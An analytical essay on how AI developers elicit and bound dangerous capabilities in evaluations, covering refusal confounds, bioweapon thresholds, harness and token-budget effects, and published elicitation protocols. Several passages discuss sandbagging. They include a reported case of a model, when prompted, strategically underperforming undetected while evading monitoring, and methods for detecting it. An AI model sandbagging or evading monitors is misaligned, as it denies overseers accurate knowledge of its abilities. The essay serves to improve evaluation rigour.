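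The two versions differed in age as well as refusal training, so even a direct comparison would not show which difference was responsible. A helpful-only version made from the final model would be a better control. Until someone tests one, a helpful-only score may be too low for a reason unrelated to refusals, and the evaluator has to include that possibility in m.

### The verdict on novel weapons

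Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to creating new ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities without claiming to be certain, so underelicitation matters little for that threshold. It judges that the model is below CB-2, but that judgment could be wrong if the model has hidden ability.

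The tests behind that verdict gave mixed results. On a task of modeling and designing RNA sequences, the final Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants. On another, predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble, it did better using its own reasoning than a specialized protein model did. Style can have little effect on these scores because a computer compares Mythos 5.1's predictions with laboratory measurements.

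The weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying appeared mostly in open-ended work judged by people. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, accepted users' framing of a problem too readily, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made laboratory plans that ignored stated constraints. The model's style may have lowered its ratings on this work, or planning a research program may be harder than predicting the properties of a sequence. The difference between the two sets of results is consistent with both explanations.

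Convergence is the weakness most likely to be a trained habit. Both experts and generalists reported that Mythos 5.1 kept proposing the same design however they prompted it, and post-training can narrow a model's answers this way. But Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools helped only somewhat with the model's weaknesses, and that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. That is reasonable evidence of a real limit. A stronger test would fine-tune the model on varied solutions to harmless design problems, then count how many distinct, workable designs it produced for new ones. If the number rose sharply, someone who stole the weights could use the same kind of fine-tuning to get more varied designs.

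Some of the other faults involve both style and ability. Mythos 5.1 gave estimates without hedges and offered optimistic plans, which it readily revised when users challenged them. The revisions suggest that the model could often recognize a problem once it was pointed out. But a user who doesn't know what to challenge won't get the better plan, and CB-2 concerns whether the model can replace that expertise. An evaluator should therefore count these faults when estimating how much the model helps novices, and give them less weight for a team of experts.

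The people using the model also affect the result. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their scenarios and standards may have differed, but some of the spread probably reflects how well each expert drew out what the model knew. For a danger threshold, the best result a plausible attacker could get matters more than the average.

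### How the assessment changed between models

Anthropic had not directly compared the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. For Mythos 5.1, it suspected that they differed.

That difference makes the two models harder to compare. In one exercise, teams of biologists and experts in using language models planned a defense against an engineered crop disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. With Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic says it ran the Mythos 5 exercise on the final model, whereas testers of Mythos 5.1 generally used the helpful-only snapshot. The newer model's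 weaker result could therefore come from the version used, or from chance, since there were only six teams in the first exercise and five in the second.

Anthropic has judged later models to be below CB-2 as well. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Mythos 5.1, says that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below it. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), no team's report in one set of exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. The allowance should cover such problems too, since an attacker might have better software.

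Mowshowitz, a writer who regularly reviews these documents, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it above. His objection is strong because Anthropic defines CB-2 in words and uses its numerical benchmarks for individual tests only as indicators. Without a value for T, nobody can check whether s + m is below it. A developer could answer the objection by stating in advance which pattern of results would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

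### Astra's results with and without refusal training

OpenAI tested both the released GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only version on three biology tests for its "Critical" level, a direct comparison that Anthropic's assessments lack. "Critical" is above "High", the level at which the treatment of refusals changed one of Astra's verdicts.

| Test | Released model | Helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 |
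| Cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Co-evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Neither the released model nor the helpful-only model crossed the threshold on any test. The helpful-only model scored about 4% higher on co-evolution, higher on cell entry, and lower on protein function, so removing the refusal training did not consistently help or hurt.

This is evidence that refusals were not hiding a large amount of ability, but weaker evidence that refusal training had no effect at all. If each of the three differences were due to chance alone, all three would favor the same version a quarter of the time, so a mixed result is likely if refusal training had no effect but also possible if it had a small one. The results also suggest using the better score from either version on each test as a precaution. An evaluator who relied on the helpful-only model alone would have recorded 0.35 for protein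 function, although the released model reached 0.40.

Refusals mattered much more on the "High" tests, which ask about laboratory work, than on the "Critical" tests, which appear to grade numerical predictions. The model may treat a request to predict a property as ordinary research. If so, the confound depends more on how the task is worded and graded than on how dangerous the ability is. It deserves the most attention when a score is just below a threshold and the task either triggers refusals or needs a person or LLM judge.

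### Prompting a helpful-only model

To conclude that a model is below a danger threshold, an evaluator needs an upper limit on its ability. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research sets out two arguments for such a limit and the assumptions behind them. For simplicity, it discusses only sandbagging in detail, but it expects that similar arguments could generally rule out other causes of underperformance.

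One argument relies on prompting a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or a habit of imitating what a human would write, and then argues that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

Training can remove a behavior only if the behavior appears during training. Redwood Research expects a general reluctance to cause harm to disappear if the developer includes some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. Sandbagging could survive if the model did it only on a few important tests that weren't in the training. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots occasionally refuse requests, which suggests that even general reluctance doesn't always disappear completely.

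A trained style creates a different problem. It appears throughout training, so the developer has many chances to correct it, but helpful-only training may not penalize short answers or repeated designs, and may even reward them if people like them. A developer who uses this argument should therefore add the model's stylistic habits to the list and check whether training discourages them.

Developers can also no longer dismiss sandbagging by assuming that models are incapable of it. Redwood Research wrote that models were probably not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. OpenAI now reports that when it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could strategically underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI designed the test to provoke this behavior, so the result doesn't show that Astra does it unprompted.

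Anthropic looked for signs of sandbagging in 500 randomly chosen transcripts of the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 on tests about known biological weapons. A grader model gave none of them more than 1 out of 10 for considering or carrying out sandbagging. If the grader catches every case, the true rate is probably below about 0.6%, because at that rate the chance of finding none would be only 5% (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). But the grader might miss some cases, since a model that hid its reasoning well could look merely incompetent.

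Redwood Research suggests watching for results that break a trend or don't fit the model's other abilities. This would catch anomalies like Mythos 5's dip on the virology task. However, a broken trend can show that a score is too low without showing the cause, which in this case appears to have been short answers.

### Fine-tuning for the dangerous task

The other argument relies on fine-tuning the model for the ability in question. The developer trains it on one set of tasks and measures it on another. The result can serve as an upper limit only if whatever holds the model back on the test also holds it back on the training tasks, the training penalizes this underperformance, and the penalty is enough to remove it.

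When there are few tasks, training a model on some of them may not correct its underperformance on the others. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on a task about colluding with other AI systems, and that task lands in the test set, the training doesn't address the underperformance. Using very similar tasks in both sets would make the training more likely to carry over to the test, but it might also teach the model a skill it didn't have. An evaluator who wants only an upper limit on how dangerous the model is can accept some teaching, because it makes the estimate too high rather than too low.

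The penalty fails when people can't recognize or demonstrate the model's best work. Agents may also do better with methods that humans wouldn't use. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. Training an agent to copy the humans could therefore make it perform worse, just as examples in an unsuitable format can.

Fine-tuning worked well at restoring the hidden skill in password-locked models when researchers had good examples of that skill. Such examples are scarce for novel biology. Anthropic notes that it could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its pre-launch evaluations would work. If graders can't tell a good design from one that looks plausible but would fail, the training may reward whichever design sounds better. So fine-tuning can give a fairly firm upper limit on a model's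 ability to solve problems with checkable answers, but a much weaker one on its ability to invent something new, which is the ability that the CB-2 threshold concerns.

### Matching the version to the threat

A developer may need several limits, because different people could get hold of different versions of a model.

| Threat | Version to test | What the testers should try |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a public product | Released model with all its safeguards | Getting past the safeguards, as well as ordinary prompting |
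| Misuse by a vetted customer | Version with relaxed safeguards | Getting past the remaining refusals |
| Theft of the weights | Helpful-only model | Fine-tuning and adding tools, with a thief's likely resources |
| Release of open weights | Helpful-only model | The same, with an allowance for methods that people develop later |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered in two of these forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A low score for Fable on a dangerous task is relevant to the public product, but it is almost no evidence of what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model.

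Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access without safeguards to Mythos 5's biological capabilities, though it did not think such attackers were currently prioritizing this. The developer can't count refusals as protection against theft, since the thief could train them away.

The testers also have to be at least as capable as the attackers they represent. Redwood Research argues that a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch terrorists who act alone, since it would have more people and more skill. But no team can represent everyone who might work on an open model over the following years. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and add safeguards if the results show they're needed. It can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded,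 so m has to cover future progress from the start.

### Results before and after safeguards

Developers should publish scores both with and without safeguards, because a model may be able to do more than its safeguards let users access. Suppose the danger threshold is 60% and two models each score 5% with their safeguards on. With the safeguards off, one scores 75% and the other 20%. The first model is safe only as long as nobody gets around its safeguards, while the second appears to lack the dangerous ability. If a developer published only the scores without safeguards, readers couldn't tell how well the safeguards work.

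Anthropic reported influence-campaign test results for two versions of Claude Opus 5. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run a campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused, so testing only that version would have left the model's ability unknown.

Testing both versions can also reveal faults in the helpful-only model, as Astra's protein-function scores did. The main objection is that trials with human experts are slow and expensive. A developer could limit the expense by running automated tests on both versions, then giving the human experts only the one that did better. The developer should also report which version produced each score. In the summary of its document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations in that part on the final snapshot, but in the detailed account it attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot.

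### What rules and company policies require

Company policies differ in how much they specify. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to approximating the full capability an attacker could extract from a model, by testing with the most capable settings, advanced supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses test tasks on safety grounds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

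The California law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, but it lets them choose the elicitation method.

The EU code is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimize the risks of underelicitation and of deception by the model. The chapter mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and additional computing time as possible methods. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing, and must test the model with tools and software like those it is expected to have once it is in use.

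The chapter also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and it names underelicitation as one of the uncertainties to consider. That margin corresponds to m in the inequality. The chapter doesn't specify the margin's size, so a developer still has to justify a number, or at least a range, with evidence about its own model.

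## Testing a claim that a model was underelicited

A critic can blame almost any low score on poor elicitation, because nobody can try every prompt, tool and training method. If a new prompt raises the score, the critic was right, but if it doesn't, the critic can still reply that a better prompt exists. To make "the model has hidden ability" testable, the critic has to name a cause and a result that would count against the claim. For example, the critic could claim that the model loses points by leaving out routine steps and will gain at least 10 points on new tasks when told to include them. A smaller gain would then count against the claim.

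People also tend to confuse three claims. The easiest to prove is that a better score is possible, since one better result is enough. Showing that the model's style caused the shortfall is harder, because it takes an experiment that changes only the style. Whether the shortfall changes a decision depends on the threshold. For example, refusals lowered GPT-6 Astra's raw scores on both virology and tacit knowledge, but they changed the verdict only on tacit knowledge. A developer setting a safety margin mainly needs to know the size of the shortfall. The cause matters for choosing a remedy and predicting which other tests will have the same problem.

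### Changing only the manner of the answers

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to testing and running language models, examines several causes of misleading scores by holding the model and data fixed and changing one main condition at a time. An evaluator can test a suspected habit of style in the same way:

1. Write down the habit, the expected gain and the result that would refute the claim. Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a format for registering such plans in advance in *PREP-Eval*.
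2. Divide the tasks into two sets. Develop the new prompt or training examples on one set and keep the other for the final measurement, so that the gain can't come from tailoring the prompt to known tasks.
3. Fix the model version, tools, token budget and number of attempts. Change only the instructions or examples that govern the manner of the answer, and include a control prompt of similar length that says nothing about style.
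4. Have graders mark the content without knowing which prompt produced each answer. If the layout gives this away, a neutral rewrite can hide it, provided someone checks that the rewrite hasn't changed the content.
5. Repeat everything with a comparison model, spending the same time and computing power on it.

The evaluator should also regrade the original answers with the new grading method. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes re-scoring, which reuses a model's stored answers, from re-generation, which produces new ones. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the grading exactly, because the answers stay the same. Suppose a model's score rises from 40% to 45% when graders re-mark its old answers for content alone, and to 58% when it writes new, fuller answers. The grading accounts for 5 points of the gain and the new answers for 13.

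### Subtracting the comparison model's gain

Some of those points might have gone to any model that received clearer instructions. The comparison model provides an estimate of how many. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences:

effect of style = (tested model after − before) − (comparison model after − before)

If the tested model rises from 40% to 58% and the comparison model from 45% to 57%, the tested model gains 18 − 12 = 6 points more. If the comparison is fair, the evaluator can attribute those 6 points to the tested model's style.

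This comparison is often unfair. The comparison model may have the same habit, in which case part of its 12-point gain comes from style and the 6-point estimate is too low. A comparison model that starts at 90% can't gain more than 10 points, however much the new prompt helps. And an evaluator who developed the prompt by reading the tested model's mistakes has favored that model, even if they spent equal hours on both.

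Chance could also explain the 6 points. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 19 points if the four scores are treated as independent, and reducing it to 6 would take about 1,000 tasks. Using the same tasks for all four scores usually reduces the margin, because an unusually hard set lowers them all.

The most serious objection is that models respond differently to the same help for reasons unrelated to style. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses, or "scaffolds," on general tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst harness was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. That is a 22-point difference between the models, although the experiment was not designed to correct a stylistic habit. One harness also had a different browsing tool, which may explain part of the gap.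 The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

Several comparison models are better than one. If three of them gain 5, 12 and 19 points from the same treatment, an 18-point gain in the tested model is not unusual.

### Telling style apart from other causes

A gain that remains after the subtraction may still have another explanation. The table lists the main alternatives and an observation that would support each.

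| Rival cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Weak tools | Better tools raise the score when the instructions on style stay the same |
| Small token budget | Failed attempts end at the limit, and the score keeps rising as the budget grows |
| Faulty tasks or grading | Stored answers gain credit when experts or corrected software re-mark them |
| Sandbagging | The model does worse when it appears to be under test than on the same work in ordinary use |
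| New learning during fine-tuning | The original model never produces such answers in many attempts, and the gain grows steadily with the number of training examples |

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave six models far more tokens than evaluators typically allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. Compared with the typical budget, the larger one added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and on HealthBench, a medical one. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Still, the results suggest that a small token budget could plausibly explain a low score only on some tests.

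A small token budget and a habit of stopping early can produce the same short, incomplete answer. The evaluator can tell them apart by checking how many tokens were left when the model stopped. If most of the budget was unused, the limit didn't cut the model off in the middle of a calculation.

Faulty settings can have much larger effects. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins with a passage of reasoning, so it was cut off before reaching its answer and returned nothing. Dropping the line-break stop, allowing a large enough budget, and removing the reasoning before grading raised its score by 85.9 points. The model's style contributed, since a model that answered immediately would have received credit. But the gain came from correcting the test, so it would be misleading to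 describe it as hidden ability brought out by better prompting.

Wrong answer keys are harder to find. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated check of 998 flagged questions confirmed an error in 238 and found the key to be right in 653. When most models disagree with the key, the question is worth rechecking, without assuming that the models are right.

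Fine-tuning can overcome both a trained writing style and sandbagging, so it can't show which one lowered a model's score. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), it was the most effective method tested on password-locked models. Another check is to add random noise to the model's weights. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports evidence that this makes an honest model steadily worse but can improve one that is deliberately underperforming.

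New learning is an alternative explanation for a higher score only when the evaluator has changed the model's weights, and distinguishing it from better elicitation depends on how many attempts the original model gets. To test whether style lowered the score, training the model on unrelated tasks in the desired style is cleaner than training it on examples of the task itself, because it teaches the model less of the knowledge it may have lacked.

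### What published protocols require

The evaluation organization METR published an elicitation protocol in March 2024 (METR, 2024). The protocol is meant to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available supporting software. They then study its failures on development tasks before running it on separate test tasks.

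The protocol handles failures according to how easily someone could correct them:

- A "spurious" failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix would work on nearly any task. Examples are ethical refusals, wrong formatting, and "laziness," such as describing how to do a task instead of doing it. The evaluator must fix these even on the test tasks, or count the attempt as a success.
- A "real" failure has no obvious fix. If the model misunderstands a technical concept, the evaluator should try to improve it on the development tasks but must accept any failures that remain in the test.
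- A "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, for instance. The evaluator can either correct such failures in the test or make a reasonable effort on the development tasks and accept the rest.

METR's description of spurious habits is a useful test for a style prior. The habit should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct it. Always assuming that the user will finish the job fits this description. The short answers that probably lost Claude Mythos 5 points on a virology task are a borderline case, because a nonspecialist could see that an answer was short but might not know which laboratory steps were missing.

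An outside reviewer can check the evaluator's work by reading an explanation of every failed attempt. METR also lists warning signs, including low scores on easy tasks, large differences between attempts at the same task, and exclusions that lower the overall score. It recommends trying the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are familiar. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team later tries to find one.

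These rules are sensible, but METR had not yet run a full evaluation with them and called its recommendations informed guesses. Counting every spurious failure as a success can also overstate ability, just as counting refusals as correct does. In July 2026, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still referred readers to METR's wider example protocol for testing agents, which builds on this one.

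The UK AI Security Institute's protocol puts more emphasis on experimental design. Researchers must set a suitable baseline, state what type of analysis they are doing, run a pilot study and keep test material out of training. They also look for egregious failures to fix, and try any prompting techniques that might help. They must report both negative and positive results, partly to avoid duplicated work. Negative results also show how many techniques researchers tried to get a positive one. If an evaluator tries 20 useless prompts and tests each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

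### An attempt to overturn past evaluations

In 2024, one researcher set out to show that some published evaluations had missed important abilities, starting with GPT-3.5-turbo's chess. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) reports that small changes in a prompt's wording could move the original model's rate of illegal moves from about 5% to more than 25%. Fine-tuning largely removed these differences, but the model's play still depended on the prompt's layout. The researcher argued that if evaluators fine-tune a model in one format, someone else might find another format that works far better.

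The researcher then looked for a general way to find such formats. In one experiment, copies of GPT-4o-mini learned to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, each copy using a different pair of labels. All could do the same task in French. When the prompt asked for the opposite of the usual label, only copies trained with natural labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative," ever succeeded. The training hadn't included this instruction, so the choice of labels affected how well the skill carried over.

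After five months, the researcher reported that the attempt to falsify past evaluations had so far failed. The researcher still had no reliable method for finding better formats, and an experiment with specially generated training examples had given disappointing results. This is only weak evidence that the evaluations were right, because one person using OpenAI's fine-tuning service could try only a small part of what a determined attacker might. But it does show that a general finding about sensitivity to format is far from proof that a particular evaluation reached the wrong conclusion.

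Other researchers also questioned how far the chess result applied. One suggested that the model might simply have needed more training data, and asked the author to replace the post's title, which made a general claim about fine-tuning. The post now has a narrower title.

### A claim that failed its test

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Skeptics accused METR of poor elicitation, arguing that its general-purpose harnesses must understate time horizons because developers had put so much work into their own coding products.

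METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested the claim on two models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in both Anthropic's Claude Code and METR's harness, and GPT-5 ran in both OpenAI's Codex and METR's harness. Across many random resamples of the data, Claude Code outperformed METR's harness in 50.7% and Codex did in 14.5%, so neither product had a clear advantage.

The researcher also checked some of the other possible causes. The grading software had rejected a few correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR regraded them. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code still seemed to be improving when it reached its token limit, but quadrupling the limit barely changed its time horizon.

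The transcripts did contain signs of trained habits. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex with offers to a user who wasn't there, such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR did not measure whether this lowered the score. In one attempt, Opus 4.5 noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. Such a habit could lower scores, but one example isn't enough to estimate by how much.

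The result does not prove that the harnesses are equally good. METR acknowledged that its setup for the commercial products was rough and that a version of GPT-5 specialized for Codex might do better. The dispute continued in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical article, where someone argued that OpenAI's models generally do better in Codex and was told that METR had tested this and found no significant difference. Other evidence from coding supports METR's finding. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness altered a model's success rate by at most 8 points, although the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

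### A low score that better elicitation raised

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its scores compare the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need. Early results were extremely low. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff went through 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning to find out where the models went wrong.

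In July 2026, OpenAI found that much of the difficulty its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had with the games came from the harness. The model also seemed slow and confused in the recorded games. The harness was deleting its private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

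This showed that a better score was possible, but the earlier score was low because of a loss of memory, not a style prior. OpenAI had not changed the weights or added instructions about style. Someone who had seen only the transcripts could easily have blamed a trained habit of overthinking. OpenAI didn't publish separate scores for the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

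It is less certain whether GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the Opus score came from the official harness and a different, semi-private set of games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. A fair comparison would run both models on the same games with equally good memory settings. It was also unclear whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the official harness may have favored Opus 5 from the start.

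François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were acceptable. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons unequal, and asked developers to report the settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize later confirmed the effect on a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories. At "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other. Its best score in the standard harness, at maximum effort, was 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

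The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role in its headline. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official harness. If that harness stayed the same, the newer model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the better memory settings account for most or all of the remaining 37 points.

### Who has to prove what

Many evaluators treat scores as lower bounds, because a failure may only reflect poor elicitation. METR describes its time horizons this way, and McFadyen and colleagues say the same of results from their deliberately simple methods. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that early warning depends on the best performance an agent can reach, because abilities that appear only in favorable conditions may soon become common. On this view, a developer who says a model is safe must show that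 better elicitation wouldn't change that conclusion.

The objection is that an open-ended allowance for unknown elicitation methods makes evaluations uninformative. If such methods might always add another 30 points, a low score can never show that a model is below a threshold. Developers would also have little reason to elicit capabilities carefully, since critics could dismiss a thorough test as easily as a careless one.

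METR's 2024 protocol sets a reasonable limit on what evaluators must rule out. They don't have to show that another team couldn't try 100 strategies and find one that works dramatically better within a week, but they must be able to say that they know of no method that would predictably produce a large gain. Once they can say this, it is fair to expect a critic to name such a method and test it, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3.

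Results from earlier retests can also limit the allowance. If later teams had retested ten earlier models and never raised a score by more than 8 points, an allowance of 10 points would be defensible for a similar model and test. METR has outlined research that could help quantify this allowance. The two harness disputes show why the evidence has to come from similar tests. Commercial harnesses did not clearly improve METR's coding results, while two memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the puzzle games by 25 points.

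It is harder to put the burden of proof on outside critics when they usually can't fine-tune a leading model or see its private reasoning, and so may be unable to run the test that would prove them right. Even METR said that its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested partly on OpenAI's own statements about elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. When a critic without that access names a specific habit and predicts how many points it takes off the model's score, the developer can run the experiment and should publish the result, even if the prediction fails.
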